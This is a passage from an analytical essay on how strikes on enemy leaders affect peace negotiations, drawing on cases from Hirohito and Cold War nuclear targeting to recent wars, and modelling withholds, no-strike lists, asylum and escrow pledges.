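States and armed groups that lose leaders also try to kill the other side's leaders. On 19 October 2024, three weeks after Israel killed Nasrallah, a Hezbollah drone hit Benjamin Netanyahu's house in Caesarea while he and his wife were away. The attack did not prevent the ceasefire in Lebanon the following month.

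In 2022 the US Justice Department charged a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guard with trying to hire someone to kill John Bolton, a former national security adviser, probably in revenge for the American strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani in 2020. In 2024 it alleged that a Guard official had asked for a plan to kill Trump, then a candidate. Iran denied both plots. Such threats can last for years after the strike that prompted them, and may not end with a ceasefire. They can also affect talks. On 8 April 2026 Trump said that Vance might miss the Islamabad meeting because of security concerns, according to The War Zone, though Vance did go.

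An alleged attack can also disturb negotiations. On 29 December 2025 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Ukraine had sent 91 drones at Vladimir Putin's residence in the Novgorod region. Trump and Zelensky had met in Florida the day before to discuss a peace plan. Lavrov said Russia would stay in the talks but revise its negotiating position. Zelensky called the story a lie meant to wreck the talks and justify new attacks on Kyiv.

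Putin told Trump by phone about the alleged Ukrainian attack on his residence, and Trump said at first that he was very angry. Within days the Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had found no Ukrainian attempt on the residence. Russia's defence ministry published footage of a wrecked drone and gave an American military attaché what it called decoded flight data. On 4 January Trump said he did not believe the strike had happened. Russia still cited the alleged attack as its reason for firing an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile, at western Ukraine a few days later. The claim did not stop the diplomacy, and American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi later that month.

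Russia could use the story this way without a real attack. Such claims become more plausible as more people believe that states can find and hit leaders anywhere. In this case, it took American intelligence, which could observe the battlefield independently, to persuade the mediator that the claim was false.

### Taiwan

China appears to have rehearsed an attack on Taiwan's leadership. In 2015 Chinese state television showed soldiers at a training base in Inner Mongolia storming a building that closely resembled Taiwan's Presidential Office. Czech military intelligence said in 2025 that Chinese diplomats had followed Hsiao Bi-khim, then Taiwan's vice-president-elect, on a visit to Prague in March 2024 and had planned to stage a collision with her car. They did not go through with it, and Beijing denied wrongdoing. Neither episode shows whether China intends to kill or capture Taiwan's leaders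 in a war, or how well it could track them.

Taiwan has prepared for losing contact with its leaders. In December 2025 its defence ministry told parliament that if China attacked suddenly, military units would fight under decentralised command without waiting for orders. The plan makes a strike on Taipei less useful to China, but local commanders who lost contact with Taipei would have to decide for themselves whether a Chinese exercise had become an invasion. That would be difficult because China often holds large exercises around the island, including live-fire drills later in December 2025.

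## What could keep alive someone able to make peace?

Taiwan's plan would keep its units fighting after they lost contact with their leaders, but someone would still have to tell them to stop. Whether that person survives depends partly on the attacker, which can spare certain people and promise to keep sparing them after a deal. Governments have spared enemy leaders before, mostly out of self-interest.

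### Sparing Hirohito

In the summer of 1945 American officials wanted Emperor Hirohito alive because they expected to need him to stop the Japanese army. On 18 July the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1945) advised Truman to avoid any statement or action that might keep the Allies from using the emperor's authority to order a surrender, including by troops outside Japan. Henry Stimson (1947), the secretary of war at the time, put Japan's army at about five million men in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, with roughly three million of them outside the home islands. Invading Japan would not have disarmed the troops abroad. American bomber crews had orders to avoid the Imperial Palace, though fires from a raid in May burned much of it.

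The United States found it harder to tell the emperor he was safe than to spare him. On 2 July Stimson proposed saying openly that the Allies did not exclude a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty. The Joint Chiefs objected that the emperor's most devoted followers might read this as a plan to depose or execute him and enthrone a relative, while radicals might read it as a promise to keep the monarchy. They preferred to say only that the Japanese would be free to choose their own government. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Stimson tried to save the assurance, and Truman told him that diplomats could convey it later. The Potsdam ultimatum of 26 July did not mention the emperor. The Department of Defense's *The Uncertain Summer of 1945* notes that nobody in Japan could be sure what unconditional surrender meant for him.

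In the bargaining model's terms, Washington had lowered q_w, Hirohito's risk of dying while the war went on, but left him uncertain about q_d, his risk after a deal. The Allied reply in August reduced that uncertainty, and Hirohito ordered the surrender. He sent members of his family to carry the order to commands overseas, where undefeated armies laid down their weapons.

Hirohito never had a binding promise of safety. SWNCC, the committee that coordinated the State, War and Navy departments, had drafted a proclamation in which he would order all Japanese forces to stop fighting and give up his powers on the same day. SWNCC's *Instructions to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur* (1945) told the Allied commander that relations with Japan were not contractual, and that he should govern through the Japanese authorities as long as this gave satisfactory results. Hirohito's safety depended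 on his usefulness to the Allies. He remained useful, never stood trial and reigned until his death in 1989.

An earlier assurance might not have shortened the war. In July the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, rejected his ambassador's advice to surrender on the single condition that the Imperial House survive. The historian Herbert Bix argues that Hirohito himself delayed, hoping that one last victory would improve the terms. If so, the man the Americans spared had helped prolong the war. Stimson thought the atomic bombs were decisive, though he was writing to defend their use. Sparing Hirohito made the surrender easier to carry out, but it does not explain why he chose to surrender.

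### Who would turn off a nuclear war?

American nuclear planners later made sparing enemy leaders a written option. In 1973 the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169, which reviewed nuclear policy for Richard Nixon, proposed that the United States spare the enemy's national command in a limited nuclear war. Its leaders could then "discern the nature of US attacks, restrain their forces, and negotiate". The group conceded that this might fail if the enemy would accept any losses or had no means to pause and reconsider. If the war escalated anyway, the group wanted the United States to destroy the regime and its control apparatus. Nixon adopted the new approach in January 1974 in a directive, NSDM-242.

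The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974) set out two kinds of protection for targets. Planners had to keep a "prohibited" category out of an attack plan, while an "optional withhold" left the decision until the moment of attack. For example, planners could not include Moscow's government centres in a strike on Soviet naval bases, but in a general attack on Soviet military forces the president could choose whether to hit them. The largest option, which also covered industry and the political system, had no separate withhold for the government.

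Jimmy Carter replaced NSDM-242 with a directive called PD-59 in July 1980. Two of his staff had circulated a draft in May (Odom and Welch 1980, *Nuclear Employment PD*). It provided for attacking the Soviet political control system either promptly or after a "relatively prolonged withhold", and aimed to preserve the chance to bargain for an end to the war. But it also allowed the first strikes to concentrate on military targets, including command and communications. Soviet leaders might have survived those strikes with no way to order a ceasefire.

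When news leaked of President Carter's nuclear targeting directive, PD-59, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, Jeremy Stone, asked "Who would be there to turn off the war" if the United States had destroyed the Soviet command centres. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) quotes him and describes similar worries at the State Department. Marshall Shulman, an adviser on Soviet affairs there, expected the emphasis on leaders to make Moscow feel more vulnerable and the balance less stable.

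Ronald Reagan's October 1981 directive, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, gave another reason for waiting. It ranked Soviet leaders second among targets, after nuclear forces, but required options to hold back strikes on the leaders for a long period. With its leaders and industry still at risk, Moscow would have "a strong incentive to seek conflict termination". The 1974 guidance, by contrast, would have spared a Soviet leader because he could give orders.

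The opposing view is that threatening leaders prevents wars. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted deterrence to threaten "what the Soviet leadership values most highly: namely, itself", along with its military power and political control. The think tank NIPP (2023) quotes him with approval. According to History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*, a February 1982 briefing for Reagan named the Kremlin leadership as a primary target of retaliation.

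A state can threaten leaders in peacetime and spare them once fighting starts. But a leader who doesn't know that his enemy will hold back has reason to authorise his forces to fire without him. A contributor to War on the Rocks argues that the United States should now stop targeting an adversary's leaders, nuclear forces and command systems, because enough Russian and Chinese weapons would survive to make such strikes pointless. No country has fought a nuclear war under any of these policies, so there is no evidence that sparing leaders would bring anyone to negotiate.

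### A prisoner with standing

Pakistani and American agents arrested Abdul Ghani Baradar, a co-founder of the Taliban and deputy to its leader, Mullah Omar, in Karachi in February 2010. Afghan officials said he had been in touch with President Hamid Karzai's government, and some accused Pakistan of seizing him to keep control of any talks. If they were right, his arrest deprived Afghanistan of a negotiator for more than eight years.

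Pakistan freed Abdul Ghani Baradar in October 2018 at the request of Zalmay Khalilzad, the American envoy, who wanted someone with enough standing to make the Taliban keep a deal. Baradar soon headed the Taliban's political office in Doha, and on 29 February 2020 he signed an agreement with the United States.

The Taliban kept the part of their agreement with the United States that mattered most to Washington, which was to stop attacking American troops. No American died in combat in Afghanistan for almost 18 months, until an Islamic State bomber killed 13 at Kabul airport. But the agreement left out the Afghan government, which the Taliban went on fighting and overthrew in August 2021. Baradar had committed the Taliban to a deal whose main term, an American withdrawal, they already wanted. They had begun talking to American officials before his release. He kept his standing through a long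 detention, but the talks might have succeeded without him.

### What protection does to the bargain

Protecting a leader can help or hurt a negotiation, depending on when the protection ends. The leader in the earlier example would give up 0.4 of the prize to escape certain death. Suppose a deal fails only if someone kills him and his successor then abandons it. Suppose also that the successor would do so four times in five, and that a failed deal leaves A worse off by 0.1. The numbers are invented.

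| When he is protected | q_w | q_d | Most he will concede | Least A will accept | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Only until he signs | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 | No range |
| During the war and after a deal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Only after he signs | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

Protecting a leader only until he signs is worse than not protecting him at all, because it makes him safer talking than agreeing. Protecting him only once he signs gives the widest bargaining range, but he has an even chance of dying before then. Ideally, the attacker would keep him safe while he talks and after he signs, and put him in danger only if he walks out. But an attacker that said this openly would be treating its negotiating partner as a hostage, and few people would agree to negotiate on those terms.

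### Withholds and no-strike lists

A temporary withhold makes talks more likely. The best evidence is the case of Araghchi and Ghalibaf in March 2026, since both survived and met the American vice-president within weeks. But the attacker can end a withhold without telling anyone, and he gives up so little by granting one for a few days that he would do it even if he were planning an ambush. Suppose a sincere government would grant one 90 percent of the time and a treacherous government 80 percent. After being granted one, a negotiator who had thought the two equally likely would raise his estimate that the government was sincere only from 50 to 53 percent.

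A standing withhold could cover an office, such as foreign minister, instead of a named person. It would then protect successors too, and would not mark one man as the enemy's favourite. It lowers q_w and q_d together, so it does not make the leader concede more, but A can settle for less because the deal is more likely to last. The protected government could abuse it by appointing a general as foreign minister. No government is publicly known to have offered such a withhold in a recent war, so the idea is untested.

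Targeting software could enforce limits on killing negotiators. The American military already keeps a no-strike list of places that the law protects, such as hospitals, and a restricted list of lawful targets that commanders may hit only under set conditions. A negotiator who is also a commander belongs on the restricted list. The software could exclude him from its proposed targets until the defence minister or president personally lifted the restriction, and record who lifted it. This would prevent mistakes and unauthorised strikes by subordinates, but it would not stop the minister or president from deciding to kill him.

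No-strike lists have failed before. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, partly because the databases meant to prevent such errors had its old address. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which was on the no-strike list, because the crew had taken off without that information. People are harder to keep off a target list than buildings because they move. To avoid killing a negotiator who is visiting a general's flat, an army has to know he is there, which means keeping the same up-to-date information on him that it would need to kill him.

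The other side can't inspect that file either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. The rivals, it points out, would have to trust both the AI systems they knew about and the assurance that there were no others. A negotiator would similarly have to believe that no second list existed.

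### Hosts and allies

A host state reduces the risk a negotiator faces from travel and meetings. But Pakistan's fighter escort to Islamabad protected negotiators only as far as the border, and Qatar's role as host did not stop Israel from bombing Doha. A host deters an attack best when the attacker has something to lose by offending it.

For leaders who need a host country after the deal, q_d is the important term. Nigeria gave asylum to Charles Taylor, Liberia's president, in August 2003, and Liberia's warring parties signed a peace agreement a week after he left. In 2006 Nigeria gave in to international pressure and let him go to face trial. A war crimes court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. The asylum offer helped to end a war, but Nigeria's decision to let him be tried gives the next leader a reason to refuse exile.

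A promise from one state does little to protect a signer if its allies stay free to attack him. If two countries would each kill him with probability 0.5, and both cut that probability to 0.1, his risk of being killed after a deal falls from 0.75 to 0.19. A patron can press an ally to hold back by withholding intelligence, aircraft refuelling or diplomatic cover. Washington's request to Israel in March 2026 suggests such pressure can work, although Israel has not confirmed that it had planned to kill the two men.

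An ally with its own spies and aircraft needs less help to kill a leader, and it may deny a covert killing. It may also resent terms it didn't help write. If it signed the pledge, breaking it would be more embarrassing, but an ally that hates the deal will demand concessions in return for signing.

### Written powers and prisoners

A government can make the signer's death matter less instead of making him safer. Before talks begin, its leader can put in writing what the delegates may accept and who would replace each of them. If that raised the chance that a successor keeps the deal from 0.2 to 0.7, the least A would accept in the unprotected case would fall from 0.57 to 0.52. An ally that wanted to wreck the deal would also gain less by killing the delegate.

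Governments already use papers that authorize someone to act for a leader. The men who signed Japan's surrender aboard the USS *Missouri* carried credentials from Hirohito. Pezeshkian's claim to hold "special powers" from Iran's supreme leader was much less useful to the Americans because he did not say what they were. A leader in hiding would also have to show that the paper came from him, perhaps by having his forces visibly obey a small order in it.

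Written powers to negotiate have drawbacks for the side that issues them. An enemy who sees a list of substitutes learns who matters. Detailed limits rule out trades that nobody foresaw, while broad powers give a rival the means to replace the leader. The leader can also disown the document later, so it helps most when the generals have seen it and agreed to it.

Capturing a leader keeps his authority available for longer than killing him does. Baradar and Öcalan both resumed a political role years after their arrests. Capture also reduces L, the value he places on escaping his fate. If prison is half as bad to him as death, and he would be safe after a deal, he will concede up to 0.80 to avoid capture, compared with 0.90 to avoid being killed. Threatening capture therefore wins slightly smaller concessions, but the captor can later offer to release him.

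Both men led movements that still revered them. Without that reverence, their followers could have dismissed a prisoner's orders as the captor's words. Capture also requires troops on the ground or a cooperative government. Pakistan could arrest Baradar in Karachi, but arresting Khamenei in Tehran would have taken a much larger and bloodier operation than the air strike.

### A pledge that begins with the signature

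The most direct way to lower q_d is to promise leaders that strikes on them will end once they sign. Angola's amnesty worked this way for the commanders who outlived Savimbi. In Gaza, Trump's plan offered amnesty to Hamas members who disarmed, but Israel kept killing commanders it accused of rearming.

A usable pledge would have to specify who is covered, what counts as breaking the deal, and who judges violations. Without a judge, an attacker can always call its next strike enforcement. If the judge needed months to decide, A would be barred from striking a commander who really was preparing an attack, so A would probably insist on an exception for imminent threats. That is also the exception A would be most tempted to abuse.

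Promises to an enemy are easy to make, and Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking one. An expensive gesture would not prove good faith either, because a state that planned to cheat would pay for it too. They prefer escrow, in which a state deposits assets that it forfeits if it breaks its word. The deposit would have to be worth more to that state than killing the enemy leader who signs the agreement, and more still if the state might escape blame.

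Escrow has a weakness in this setting that does not arise in Patell and Guest's. If the money went to the dead man's government, his rivals at home would gain by killing him and blaming A. Paying it to a third party, such as a fund for war victims, would remove most of that incentive.

A new president may not feel bound by a predecessor's assurance, and Patell and Guest recommend continuing diplomacy partly to renew it. Time may help the leader a little, because information about his habits goes out of date if the other side stops collecting it.

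### The American ban on assassination

The United States already has a rule against killing people for political ends. Gerald Ford issued the first version in 1976, after a Senate committee had exposed CIA plots against foreign leaders such as Fidel Castro. Reagan's version, in Executive Order 12333 of 1981, forbids anyone working for the government to take part in assassination and forbids the intelligence agencies to ask others to do it.

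On paper, the order's ban on assassination lowers both q_w and q_d for every foreign leader. But the order does not define assassination, and a 1989 Army legal memorandum concluded that it does not cover lawful targets in wartime or attacks in self-defence. American aircraft bombed Qaddafi's compound in 1986, and an American drone killed General Soleimani in 2020. In 2026 the CIA helped Israel find Khamenei.

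The ban has had some effect on officials below the president. In 1995 the FBI investigated Robert Baer, a CIA officer in northern Iraq, over an alleged plot to kill Saddam Hussein, though prosecutors brought no charges. But a president who wants a leader dead can call the strike self-defence or amend the order, and foreign leaders cannot enforce the order in court. Congress could pass a law that defined assassination to include killing negotiators during talks, but lawmakers would be reluctant to limit a president during a war.

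### Commanders, hardliners and impostors

Immunity does shelter people who run the enemy's war, as military officers object, and the people most able to deliver a ceasefire are often those an army most wants to kill. Sparing them may still be worthwhile. If sparing a commander during the talks loses A 0.01 of the prize, and a deal is worth 0.2 of the prize more to A than fighting on, sparing him makes sense whenever it raises the chance of a deal by more than five percentage points. A can also keep bombing his launchers and empty headquarters. Immunity for one man need not extend to everyone who served him. The Allies spared Emperor Hirohito but hanged Hideki Tojo, his wartime prime minister, in 1948. However, if a deal requires many local commanders to disarm, they will need assurances of their own.

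Sparing whoever can block a deal may also reward hardliners. A moderate with no troops gets no protection, and ambitious officers learn that being dangerous keeps them alive. Protecting leaders only if they act, for example by signing an agreement or ordering a halt to fighting that their troops obey, would weaken that incentive. Protecting the whole negotiating committee would also weaken it, and would keep the committee's moderates from looking as if the enemy had picked them.

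Either side can also act in bad faith. A leader may pretend to negotiate so that he can rest and rearm, and an attacker may offer safety to draw him out of hiding. Renewing the protection often, and only in return for visible steps, limits stalling because a side that only stalls soon has nothing to show. But each renewal also gives the attacker another chance to let the protection lapse. Mediators can reduce this danger by announcing each extension and giving a day's notice before it ends, so that the leader can go back into hiding.
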